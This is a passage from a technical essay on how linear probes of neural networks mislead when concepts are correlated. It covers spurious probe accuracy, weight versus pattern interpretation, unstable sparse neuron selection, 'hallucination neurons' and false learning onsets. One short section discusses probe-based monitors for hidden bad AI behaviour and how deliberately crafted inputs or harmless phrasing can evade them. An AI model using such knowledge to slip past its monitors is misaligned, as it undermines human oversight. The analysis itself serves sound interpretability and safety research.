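Kumar and colleagues also tested probes on real networks, where their assumptions need not hold. On synthetic text, the network had to decide whether a sentence contained a number word such as "fifteen", and the probe had to predict the sentence's length. They made each sentence from ten random words and lengthened some by adding the word "pad" ten times. The network summed standard word vectors and passed the result through a small trained layer.

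The experiment on natural text used 10,000 examples from MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A version of the language model RoBERTa learned to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first. The concept was whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "nobody" or "never". Such words are more common in contradictions.

To obtain a network that did not rely on the concept, they trained it only on examples with the same concept value. On MultiNLI, for example, they left out every sentence with a negation word. They then trained probes for the concept on datasets in which its label agreed with the network's task label in a fraction κ of the examples. They varied κ by changing how many examples of each combination of labels they included. With two balanced labels, κ = 0.5 means no correlation and κ = 1 means the labels always agree.

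At κ = 0.5, the probes were right about 50 per cent of the time, as one would expect if the layer did not contain the concept. Accuracy rose with κ, although only the probe's data had changed. In related experiments on MultiNLI and two collections of tweets, Kumar and colleagues describe the accuracy as proportional to κ. The algebra above predicts roughly this. A probe that recovers the task label perfectly and reports it as the concept is right in a fraction κ of cases, so it can reach 80 per cent accuracy at κ = 0.8 even if the layer does not represent negation.

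A second measure, the spuriousness score, shows how the probe achieves this accuracy. It uses only the minority group, meaning the examples in which the two labels disagree:

ψ = |1 − A/A*|.

Here A is the probe's accuracy on the minority group, and A* is the same accuracy for a probe trained only on examples that share one task label, which therefore cannot benefit from the task feature. If A* is 90 per cent and A is 45 per cent, ψ is 0.5. A probe that relied entirely on the task label would get nearly every minority example wrong and have a ψ close to 1. In both kinds of text, ψ rose with κ, so the gain in accuracy came with more reliance on the task feature.

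The same thing happened when the layer did contain the concept. The probe was right about 94.5 per cent of the time at κ = 0.5, and both its accuracy and its spuriousness score rose from there. The higher accuracy was partly evidence for something other than the concept, though a researcher would naturally take it as better evidence for the concept. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect in the lemma, because the concept's feature left about 5.5 per cent of cases wrong and the probe could gain accuracy by using the task feature as well.

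I would not put much weight on the claim that the concept was absent from RoBERTa. Restricting the training data stops the network from learning to rely on negation words, but RoBERTa had already learned from ordinary text, which is full of them. An accuracy of 50 per cent could also come from training the probe too little. In their removal experiments, for instance, Kumar and colleagues trained each probe on real text for only one pass. The rise with κ is more convincing because it doesn't depend on whether the concept was absent or just hard to extract.

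They go on to prove that methods that remove a concept with the help of such a probe can damage the other features too.

### Training a probe without the concept

Image networks allow a more direct test, which is to train a probe for an object without any images that contain it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, did this on ResNet-50 with 148 object concepts, such as "horse", "car" and "building". For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then ran this probe on further images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as positive. They trained a second probe to tell these false positives from ordinary negative images.

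For "horse", the second probe learned to recognise horseless pictures that the first had misclassified as containing a horse. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested both kinds of probe on pictures with and without the real object. The ordinary probes were right 81 per cent of the time on average and the deliberately misaligned ones 74 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The misaligned probes therefore kept 24 of the ordinary probes' 31 percentage points above chance, though they were trained without any examples of the concept.

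The two probes also pointed in similar directions. The cosine similarity between an ordinary probe and its misaligned counterpart averaged 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For comparison, the similarity between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, was 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, and their images give this some support. The images that best matched the "car" probe showed whole street scenes, and synthetic images optimised for it contained vegetation and pieces of road. When they subtracted the part of the "car" direction shared with the misaligned probe, the vegetation and road became much less prominent. The "building" probe often responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor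 picture.

The numbers alone support a weaker conclusion. The first probe selected the false positives, so the procedure itself creates some similarity between the two probes. Suppose the first probe responded only to the shape of a horse. Its false positives would be cows and large dogs, and a second probe trained on them would also recognise horses fairly well and point in a similar direction, without either probe needing the grass in the background. The experiment shows that 74 per cent accuracy is possible without training on the concept, and 81 per cent is not far above that. It does not show how the ordinary probe divides its weight between horses and their surroundings.

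There is also evidence that these probes capture part of the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues estimated that a small step along the "dog" direction raised the network's output for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for most other classes. The training sets were also small, with 100 images and many more activations than images. A flat boundary could therefore separate the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts, so the data did little to rule out wrong boundaries. The AlphaZero probes had up to 100,000 training positions, which makes them less likely to fit accidental patterns but does not protect them against correlations in the archive.

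### Beards and neckties

Correlation can also make probes for different concepts point in similar directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. The directions for "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together in pictures of men, were similar, as were those for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open". Groups of similar directions broadly matched the groups of attributes that occur together.

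It would be wrong to infer that the network confuses beards with neckties. For yes/no concepts, the method in this study amounts to taking the average activations with the concept and subtracting the average without it. Suppose a layer represents beards along a direction a and neckties along a direction b, with a and b at right angles and of equal length. Let J and K be 1 when the beard and the necktie are present and −1 when they are absent, each in half the pictures, with correlation r. The activations are then Ja + Kb. The average difference for beards is 2(a + rb), because bearded men more often wear neckties, and for neckties it is 2(b + ra). The cosine similarity between them is

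2r / (1 + r²).

This is 0.8 when r = 0.5 and 0.98 when r = 0.8, so the two directions nearly coincide even though the network keeps the concepts completely separate. A least-squares probe would recover a and b separately in this idealised layer, so the problem is partly due to the choice of method.

Erogullari and colleagues give some evidence that the real layers contained enough information to separate such concepts. They added a penalty that pushes the directions towards right angles, which made them nearly perpendicular and, on average, only slightly worse at detecting their concepts. The effect varied by concept, with the largest improvement for "pale skin" and the largest decline for "young". Using the penalty also assumes that concept directions should be perpendicular. If the network's own directions for two concepts are not, forcing the probes to be perpendicular moves at least one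 of them away from the network's direction.

A probe can also use the absence of one concept as evidence for another when the two are negatively correlated. In CelebA, for example, people with blond hair rarely wear neckties, and maps of what each direction responded to showed that the "blond hair" direction treated a necktie as evidence against blond hair, and vice versa.

### One network, several scores

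In the text experiments, the score changed with the probe's data while the network stayed the same. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a medical setting in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a network to classify skin lesions on images without an artificial microscope-lens border. They then examined it with nine versions of an image set in which they had added the border to some of the melanomas, with correlations between the border and melanoma ranging from 0.30 to 0.94.

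The border's share of the total probe score over 18 concepts (nine artifacts and nine diagnoses) rose with the correlation in the last layers. It reached 12 per cent, about twice an equal share, although no training image had contained the border. In another network, which had learned to use the border as a sign of melanoma, the probe's score for a timestamp likewise followed the timestamp's correlation with the border, though no training image had contained a timestamp.

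Rane and colleagues count any importance for these artifacts as a false positive. That is reasonable for testing whether the network uses them, but too strict for testing whether they can be decoded. The border is visible in the test images, and a network may carry information about it without having learned to rely on it. Their own method found the border in the early layers. Such information cannot explain the change in score, however, because the network was the same throughout.

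A simulation allowed a clearer comparison because the researchers knew which concepts had no influence on the activations. They correlated these irrelevant concepts with one that did influence the activations. When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance the linear probe assigned to the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12.

### Is a correlated reading good enough for prediction?

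It matters whether the AlphaZero probes detect J or K, because the only reason to fit them was to learn something about the network. Nobody needs a probe to predict the concept, since Stockfish's formula gives its exact value for any position. The distinction might not matter to someone who only wants to predict J.

The reply is much stronger for a monitor, such as MacDiarmid and colleagues' detector of hidden bad behaviour, because the true label is unknown when the monitor runs. Its test score is a reliable estimate of its accuracy in use as long as the inputs come from the same source as the test set. A correlation that follows from a definition or the rules of chess is safe to use even on data from a new source, as long as these stay the same.

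Most correlations have no such guarantee. Suppose a researcher fits the probe g = rK on data with correlation r and then applies it to data with correlation r′, with the means and variances unchanged. Its error is 1 − 2rr′ + r², so the new score is

R² = 2rr′ − r².

For balanced yes/no concepts, a classifier that outputs K has an accuracy of (1 + r′)/2. The table shows both for probes fitted at a correlation of 0.8.

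| Correlation in the new data | R² of the regression | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 70% |
| 0 | −0.64 | 50% |

Once the correlation has halved, the regression is no better than guessing the average, but the classifier is still right 70 per cent of the time. The layer and the probe are the same in every row. The correlation might change for a chess probe if the data switch from human games to composed puzzles, in which pieces often stand on unusual squares. It might change for a monitor if someone deliberately writes inputs that have J but not K.

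Average accuracy can hide the problem even when the data do not change. If J and K agree in 90 per cent of cases, a classifier for J that detects only K is 90 per cent accurate but wrong in every case where they disagree. Those may be the cases that matter, as when a monitor misses a harmful request written in harmless language.

A researcher can also break the correlation by changing the network's activations along the probe's direction. When Erogullari and colleagues moved the activations of a face-generating network along the ordinary direction for "necktie", mustaches and eyeglasses appeared in the pictures along with the necktie. Including these other features hardly affects predictions of who wears a necktie in CelebA, because they so often appear with one, but it is a problem when someone wants to add only the necktie.

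## What do a probe's weights, and the neurons a sparse probe selects, tell us?

A probe's weights are fitted only to predict the concept as accurately as possible. An activation can improve the prediction without containing any information about the concept, so a large weight does not show that the activation carries the concept.

### Reading a concept and writing it

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate this with two channels of a brain recording, and the example works just as well for two activations. Let J be the concept and d a disturbance that has nothing to do with it, such as a heartbeat. The first activation contains both and the second contains only the disturbance:

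z₁ = J + d, z₂ = d.

Then z₁ − z₂ equals J exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second activation is statistically independent of the concept, but it gets a weight of the same magnitude as the first because subtracting it removes the disturbance.

The misleading weight can be the larger one. In a second example, two classes differ in their average on the first channel only, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second, and 0.92 for the best combination of the two, in which the second channel's weight is twice as large as the first's.

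This problem is less serious when the second activation is a noisier measure of the disturbance. If z₂ = d + n, where d is the disturbance and n is independent noise, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −D/(D + N), where D and N are the variances of d and n. If N = 9D, the second weight is a tenth the size of the first.

A weight also depends on the scale of its activation. A toy experiment in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) multiplies the only activation that carries the concept by 1,000. Logistic regression then assigns it a much smaller weight, so the weight vector points less in that activation's direction.

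To find the direction in which a layer writes a concept, one has to turn the regression around and predict the activations from the concept:

z = Ja + everything else.

Each entry of a is the amount one activation changes when J increases by one unit. Haufe and colleagues call a the activation pattern and estimate it, up to a constant factor, from the covariance of each activation with the concept. In the first example this gives (1, 0), which is right. They also prove that multiplying any linear probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations converts them into a pattern.

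They compared weights with estimated patterns on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid that mixed a weak signal with noise and a stronger disturbance. The estimated patterns correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. For the weights of a logistic regression, the correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty on absolute weights and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. All three sets of weights were large in a corner of the grid that contained only the disturbance. These weights were also stable across datasets, so a significance test would have supported the mistaken conclusion that the corner contained signal.

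The weights are the right choice for predicting the concept on new inputs, but not for deciding where a surgeon should cut, which is the example Haufe and colleagues use, or which activations a researcher should switch off. The concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues are weight vectors, so moving the activations along one can also change whatever the probe used only to cancel a disturbance.

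The weights can also depend on the fitting algorithm. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that Adam and plain gradient descent give significantly different weights when a flat boundary separates the examples perfectly.

### What the pattern gets wrong

The pattern has its own weakness with correlated concepts, the same one that affected the average differences for beards and neckties. Suppose again that a layer encodes J along a and K along b, both with variance 1 and with correlation r, and add noise that is unrelated to either. The covariance of the activations with J is

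Cov(z, J) = a + rb.

The pattern for J therefore contains r times the direction for K. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern for one brain process also highlights channels that carry any process correlated with it.

Without noise, the weights do not have this problem. A perfect probe for J must satisfy w·a = 1 and w·b = 0, whatever the correlation. If a concept K replaces the disturbance d in the first example, then a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1). Raising r from 0 to 0.5 leaves the weights at (1, −1) but changes the pattern from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). The weights don't point along a, but the probe recovers J without any contribution from K.

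Noise takes away this advantage. Let one activation carry J and another carry K, each with independent noise of variance σ². In the least-squares probe for J, the weight on K's activation divided by the weight on J's activation is

rσ² / (1 + σ² − r²).

In the pattern, the corresponding ratio is always r. For a correlation of 0.8, the two compare as follows.

| Noise variance σ² | K relative to J in the weights | K relative to J in the pattern |
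|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.8 |

When J's own activation is unreliable, K's activation gives the probe additional evidence, so the probe predicts better by using both. A probe for a concept that the network encodes weakly is therefore more likely to rely on a confounder.

Either estimate can be closer to a, depending on the layer. The pattern is better when the disturbances overlap with a but are uncorrelated with J. The weights are better when a and b are perpendicular, the concepts are correlated and there is little noise. Without knowing a and b, a researcher cannot tell which case applies.

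If labels for K are available, regressing each activation on J and K together recovers both a and b. The general formula of Haufe and colleagues amounts to this regression when the concepts are known. The estimates become imprecise when J and K are highly correlated. At r = 0.95, their variance is about ten times what it would be for uncorrelated concepts. The regression also doesn't correct for unlabeled confounders.

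### Linearly represented, linearly accessible

The difference between writing and reading also affects how many concepts a layer can hold. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. A layer linearly represents a set of concepts if its activations are a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each concept:

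z = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c_m a_m.

The concepts are linearly accessible if each also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·z is within a small error ε of cᵢ on every input. Putting the first expression into the second gives

bᵢ·z = c₁(bᵢ·a₁) + c₂(bᵢ·a₂) + … + c_m(bᵢ·a_m).

The probe works if bᵢ·aᵢ is close to 1 and the other products, which Garg and colleagues call interference, are close to 0. A concept's probe vector must therefore be nearly perpendicular to the vectors that represent the other concepts, but the representation vectors don't have to be perpendicular to one another. In the paper's example, a layer represents "cat" and "happy" in overlapping directions, yet linear probes can recover both perfectly.

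Linear representation doesn't guarantee linear access, though. Suppose a layer with two activations represents three concepts by the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and at most one concept is present in any input. The activations always identify which concept, if any, is present. A linear probe for the third concept should output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). But any linear probe's outputs at (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same sum as its outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the correct outputs sum to 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The probe must therefore be wrong by at least 0.25 at one or more of the four points. The nonlinear function max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1) is correct at all four.

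Garg and colleagues compare how many activations linear and nonlinear decoding need when at most k of m concepts are present at once. For nonlinear decoding, a number proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough. Linear decoding needs a number that grows roughly with k². If ten times as many concepts can be present at once, the requirement rises about tenfold for nonlinear decoding and a hundredfold for linear decoding, ignoring logarithms. Giving the probe a threshold makes little difference. A probe can therefore score low even when the layer represents the concept linearly, along with many others.

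Requiring a small error on every input is also stricter than requiring a high R². On correlated data, a probe for J can reach a high R² despite strong interference from K.

### Choosing among correlated neurons

Many researchers fit sparse probes to get a short list of neurons, the units that each compute a single activation. The list is easy to over-interpret when neurons are correlated, because the choice among them can be arbitrary. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, point out that when several variables are highly correlated, the lasso (regression with a penalty on absolute weights) tends to select one of them more or less arbitrarily.

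If two neurons have identical activations, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂, and so does the penalty |w₁| + |w₂| as long as neither weight is negative. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are therefore equally good, and the details of the algorithm determine which one the researcher sees.

Neurons in real networks are rarely identical, but nearly identical ones cause a similar problem. Suppose two neurons, scaled to variance 1, have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. In one sample, the first has a correlation of 0.62 with the concept and the second 0.60. Minimising half the mean squared error plus 0.3 times the sum of the absolute weights gives them weights of 0.32 and 0. In another sample, the correlations with the concept might be reversed, and the second neuron would get all the weight. With a hundred examples, a difference of 0.02 is well within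 sampling error.

Zou and Hastie propose the elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared weights. Splitting a weight of 1 into two halves reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5, so correlated neurons now share the weight. In the example, adding half the sum of squared weights to the quantity being minimised gives weights of 0.11 and 0.10. (The full method then scales the weights up again, because the two penalties together shrink them too much.) For two neurons with weights of the same sign, Zou and Hastie prove that the difference between the weights, relative to the total size of the target values, is at most

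√(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂,

where ρ is the neurons' correlation and λ₂ the strength of the squared penalty. In one of their simulations, the target depended on 15 variables, which formed three groups of near copies, and 25 further variables were irrelevant. The lasso typically kept 11 variables and the elastic net 16.

The elastic net better indicates how many neurons could have been on the list, but it doesn't help distinguish a concept from its confounder. If the first neuron encodes J, the second encodes only K, and the two neurons are strongly correlated, the elastic net gives them similar weights, just as it would if both encoded J.

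### Hallucination neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) popularized this way of selecting neurons in language models, using linear probes restricted to k neurons. They found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to respond to a single feature of the context, but warned that their methods could not prove this conclusively. Other researchers have since reported "safety neurons" and, in 2025, "hallucination neurons", a tiny fraction of a model's neurons that supposedly detect and influence the production of false answers.

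Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested the last of these claims on two related language models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B. They took 2,000 questions from each of three collections: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine). They had each model answer every question ten times, labelled a question "faithful" if all ten answers were correct and "hallucinated" if none was, and discarded the rest. They then trained a logistic regression with an absolute-weight penalty on all 348,160 neurons of the type in question and classed those with nonzero weights as hallucination neurons.

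The probes for Gemma selected 9, 8 and 4 neurons on the three collections and detected hallucinations with AUROCs of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.63. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random hallucinated case above a random faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Cavus and colleagues say that detection on the first two collections exceeds the original result, but they compare gains in AUROC with the original study's gains in accuracy, which is a different measure.

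The selected neurons were far from unique. Of the 22 neurons selected in the runs that Cavus and colleagues checked, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one unselected neuron. When they refitted the probe on random resamples of the same data, two selections shared on average 47, 69 and 45 per cent of the neurons that appeared in either. At 47 per cent, two lists of ten neurons have about six in common.

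They also ranked the neurons using a squared-weight penalty and found only 10, 25 and 0 per cent of the original selection at the top of the new ranking. This test is strict, because a neuron selected for NQ-Open had to rank among the first 4 of 348,160 to count.

The probes trained on BioASQ and NQ-Open selected no neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 when tested on BioASQ. Many different small sets of neurons evidently carry information that predicts hallucination. That information may be something like the model's uncertainty, but the probe could equally be detecting that a question is about an obscure subject.

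Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons are not unique but do have a causal effect. The evidence for the effect is weak. When they suppressed Gemma's nine TriviaQA neurons by setting them to zero, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. Suppressing randomly chosen neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent, so more than half of the fall did not depend on which neurons were chosen. In MedGemma, accuracy fell by 0.9 points when the selected neurons were suppressed and rose by 1.8 points when random ones were. The significance test compared the model with the selected neurons suppressed to the unmodified model, so it does not show that these neurons matter more than random ones.

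It is also odd that suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy, since suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should raise it. Doubling the neurons' activity lowered accuracy too. Slight general damage to the model would produce the same results, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule this out.

### A queen on 64 squares

A sparse probe can miss capturable queens in the layer that McGrath and colleagues imagine, which has one activation for each square. If each activation is 1 when a capturable queen stands on its square and 0 otherwise, a probe that gives all 64 activations a weight of 1 recovers the concept exactly.

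Now add a penalty of λ times the sum of absolute weights to the mean squared error, and leave out the constant for simplicity. If a capturable queen stands on a given square in a fraction p of positions, that square contributes p(1 − w)² + λ|w| to the total, and the best weight is

w = 1 − λ/(2p),

or zero if p is below λ/2. Suppose half the positions contain a capturable queen, and in 80 per cent of those it is on one of 16 common squares. Each common square then has p = 2.5 per cent, and the other 48 squares have about 0.2 per cent each. With λ = 0.01, the common squares get a weight of 0.8 and the others get zero. If the probe answers "yes" above 0.5, it is right 90 per cent of the time but misses every capturable queen on 48 squares of the board.

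Correlation makes this worse. Suppose the layer has one more activation, which is 1 when the queen is on the capturing player's half of the board, where all 16 common squares lie. As before, this agrees with the concept in 90 per cent of positions. The best penalised probe now gives this activation a weight of 0.89 and all 64 others a weight of zero. Once the probe has this weight, adding a weight for any single square would reduce the error by less than it would increase the penalty. Accuracy is still 90 per cent, but the probe now detects only the confounder, although the layer contains the exact concept and an unpenalised regression would find it.

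These thresholds don't apply directly to AlphaZero, because its probes for yes/no concepts used a logistic function and its activations vary in scale. Larger activations need smaller weights, which are penalized less. The bias towards compact signals remains, and it could particularly affect pawn concepts, because there are more pawns on the board than any other type of piece.

McGrath and colleagues report what may be a real case. Their probes could predict either player's piece count from the raw board, but could predict the difference between the two counts only after training. They attribute this to the penalty, which allows the probe to use only a small part of the input. There is another possible explanation if the difference means White's count minus Black's. AlphaZero's input shows the board from the side of the player to move, so the weights needed to compute the difference change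 sign every turn, and a linear probe's weights are fixed. The separate counts would still look readable, because both players lose pieces as a game goes on, so one player's count is a good estimate of the other's.

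## Does a concept become decodable when the network learns it?

If a probe relies on a confounder, the rise in its score on a what-when-where plot shows when the confounder became decodable. A reader could mistake this for when the network learned the concept, even though the network may never have learned it.

### A false onset

Let J be the concept and K its confounder, both with variance 1 and with correlation r. At each checkpoint, the layer encodes K along some direction a, and the rest of the activations are noise unrelated to J and K. Any weighted sum of the activations is then

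w·z = (w·a)K + w·noise,

and its correlation with J is exactly r times its correlation with K, whatever the weights. The R² of the best linear probe is the highest squared correlation that any weighted sum can reach. So if K's score at checkpoint t is q(t), J's score is

R²(t) = r² q(t).

The table shows this calculation for invented values of q(t) and a correlation of 0.8. It also includes a third concept, L, which is correlated with K at 0.6.

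| Training step | Score for K | Score for J (r = 0.8) | Score for L (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 16,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 32,000 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 64,000 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 128,000 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

The network never learns J or L, but their probe scores both rise fivefold between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, exactly when K's does. Probe scores for many concepts in AlphaZero also rise together from about 32,000 steps. AlphaZero may have learned all of these concepts then, or it may have learned a few properties that correlate with the rest.

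A fixed threshold makes the results more misleading. If a concept counts as learned once its score reaches 0.4, the network learns K by 32,000 steps, J by 64,000 and L never. This order reflects only how strongly each concept correlates with K, though it looks like a progression from easy concepts to hard ones.

A false onset can also hide a real one. If the network did learn J at 100,000 steps, J's score could only rise from about 0.6 towards 1, and a rule that dates learning to the first clear improvement would still give 32,000 steps for J.

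### Patterns in Hex

We can check a probe's estimate of when a network learned a concept by finding out when the network starts to act on that concept. Lovering, Forde and colleagues did this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* with an AlphaZero-style agent for the board game Hex. Two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, here on a 9 × 9 board. Black wins by connecting the top edge to the bottom, and White by connecting left to right. The researchers examined 21 checkpoints of the agent's eight-layer network.

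The nine patterns come from guides for human players. In a "bridge", for example, two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them, and filling either cell would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other. Seven of the patterns concern connections like this. The other two concern cells that nobody should fill, because they cannot affect the result or because they effectively belong to one player already.

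For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards and used about 2,000 of them to train the probe. They placed the pattern on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. The boards without the pattern had matching pieces, but with the pattern's own pieces in random cells, so a probe could not succeed by counting pieces. These were the long-term versions, and the short-term versions had extra pieces connecting the pattern to the edges of the board, so that using the pattern was enough to win. As a control, the researchers scrambled the cells of every board in the same way and trained a second probe on the network's activations for the scrambled boards. They calculated selectivity by subtracting the second probe's accuracy from the first's.

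The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern. On boards with connecting patterns, the agent lost the game unless it found the right reply. On boards with cells not worth filling, it passed the test if it left those cells empty while playing the game out against itself.

The agent's behaviour improved about halfway through training. It improved earlier with search than when the network chose moves alone, and the first improvements in behaviour came before the first improvements in probe accuracy. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search discovers the patterns first, and that the network then learns them as it is trained to predict the search's choices. By the end, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win, although it still made pointless moves in a quarter of the tests for the other two. These moves don't show that it failed to recognise those cells, because its training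 rewarded winning but didn't penalise wasted moves in a won game.

The evidence that search came before the network is fairly good, because the researchers scored both on the same boards in the same way. The evidence that behaviour came before decodability is weaker, because it depends on defining a first improvement as a 5 per cent increase over the baseline. Suppose the pass rate rises from 5 to 95 per cent during training and the probe's accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent, and that at every checkpoint both have completed the same fraction of their rise. The pass rate gains its first 5 points after about 6 per cent of its rise, but the probe gains 5 points only after 25 per cent. Behaviour would seem to improve first even though both made the same relative progress throughout. In the study itself, both levelled off near the end of training.

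The order also depends on which aspect of behaviour one measures. The network's score for the correct move began to stand out from its scores for other moves well before the agent reliably chose that move. An agent with search can also pass a forced test without knowing the pattern, by trying the right reply in its search and finding that it wins.

The artificial boards reduce the problem of correlated concepts, because the researchers controlled what appeared alongside each pattern. But positions with random pieces differ from those in the agent's own games, so a probe might have found the patterns earlier in ordinary positions. Lovering and colleagues also acknowledge that all their tests of connecting patterns involve stopping an opponent who is about to win, and that they ran no causal test. For example, they did not show that the agent misplays a pattern on the boards where the network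 fails to recognise it.

Their other main finding is that probes decoded short-term patterns best in the last layers and long-term patterns best in the middle ones. They suggest that short-term patterns need information from the whole board or feed directly into the choice of move. The difference could also be due to a confounder, namely which player is winning. On a short-term board, a connecting pattern completes a chain from edge to edge, so the player who has it is winning. The network computes its estimate of who is winning from the last layer, so a probe there could do well by reading that estimate. The scrambled boards do not rule this out, because moving the pattern's pieces to random cells usually breaks the chain too.

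### Checkpoints of language models

Developers of language models now often publish checkpoints, but early studies had to produce their own. *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) repeated RoBERTa's training and saved about 62 checkpoints over a million steps. It trained linear probes to predict grammatical labels such as part of speech. It tested facts, common sense and reasoning without probes, by checking which word the model assigned the highest probability in a gap or which of several sentences it assigned the highest probability.

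The grammatical probes made 97 per cent of their improvement in the first fifth of training. Scores on most of the tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training to reach 97 per cent of their best value, and the model never learned many of the reasoning tasks. The correlation between a concept and its confounder cannot produce a false order when learning is timed this way, because it lowers the best score and all the other scores by the same factor.

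Liu and colleagues compared their grammatical probes with classifiers trained on random word vectors and on vectors that ignore context. These classifiers show how much a probe can achieve by recognising the word alone. They also tested grammar without a trained probe by checking whether the model assigned a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one. Scores on most of these tests improved as early as the probes' scores or earlier. The conclusion that grammar comes before facts therefore doesn't depend on what the probes detected.

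A more recent study shows how an accuracy threshold can create the order in which concepts seem to emerge. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, at intervals of 1,000 steps. The probes had to distinguish paired sentences that differed in only a word or two. Some pairs contrasted a morally loaded word with a neutral one ("betrayed" and "greeted"), and others contrasted words whose moral significance depended on context, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. A concept's onset was the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over the layers, reached 70 per cent. The table compares the onsets with the accuracy of a simple classifier whose only input is which words a sentence contains.

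| What distinguishes the sentences | Accuracy from words alone | Onset (step) | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Positive or negative adjective | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning in context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical correctness | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

Distinctions that were easier to make from words alone had earlier onsets, so Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the order by itself is not evidence that the model learned moral meaning in stages. The gap between the last two onsets is also too small to interpret, because the onset for moral meaning in context was 4,000 steps in two splits of the data and 7,000 in two others.

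To control for individual words, Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of their contrasting words. On the fully trained model, the probe was right 85 per cent of the time and the words-only classifier 60 per cent. Over the early checkpoints, the probe's accuracy on the fourth type rose from 55 per cent to about 82 per cent, with most of the rise between steps 2,000 and 9,000. This is much better evidence of when the model came to represent moral meaning in context, although all four types could still share another confounder.

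Another approach is to hold the suspected confounder constant. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) studied six models trained on 831 hours of spoken Dutch. To measure how well the models captured similarity of meaning, they compared words only within the same part of speech, so a model that had only learned to separate nouns from verbs would not score any higher. They also took every measurement on a model trained on non-speech sounds, to separate the effects of learning speech from those of the recordings' acoustics.

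Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, point out that nobody has independently validated the assumption behind such studies, that changes in a probe's score directly reflect what the model is learning. They compared probe scores with the gradient g of the model's prediction error, which shows how a small change in each activation would affect that error. For 12 concepts and 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, they computed the share of the squared gradient that lies along the probe's directions:

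π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²,

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 taken from the probe's weights. With k such directions among d activations, random directions would capture a share of k/d on average. Their measure, concept energy, is log₂(π / (k/d)) minus the same quantity for a control probe trained on random labels for words. A positive value means that the model's predictions are more sensitive to the concept's directions than to the control probe's.

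The first clear peak in concept energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. Training may therefore act on a concept's directions before the probe can use them well. But many of the energy curves have several peaks, and taking the earliest makes energy more likely to come first. The directions also come from the probe, so if a probe for part of speech relies on how common a word is, both energy and selectivity reflect word frequency, and the order in which they change is not evidence about part of speech. The random labels control for memorised words but not for a probe's reliance on word frequency.

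### Decodable before the model can answer

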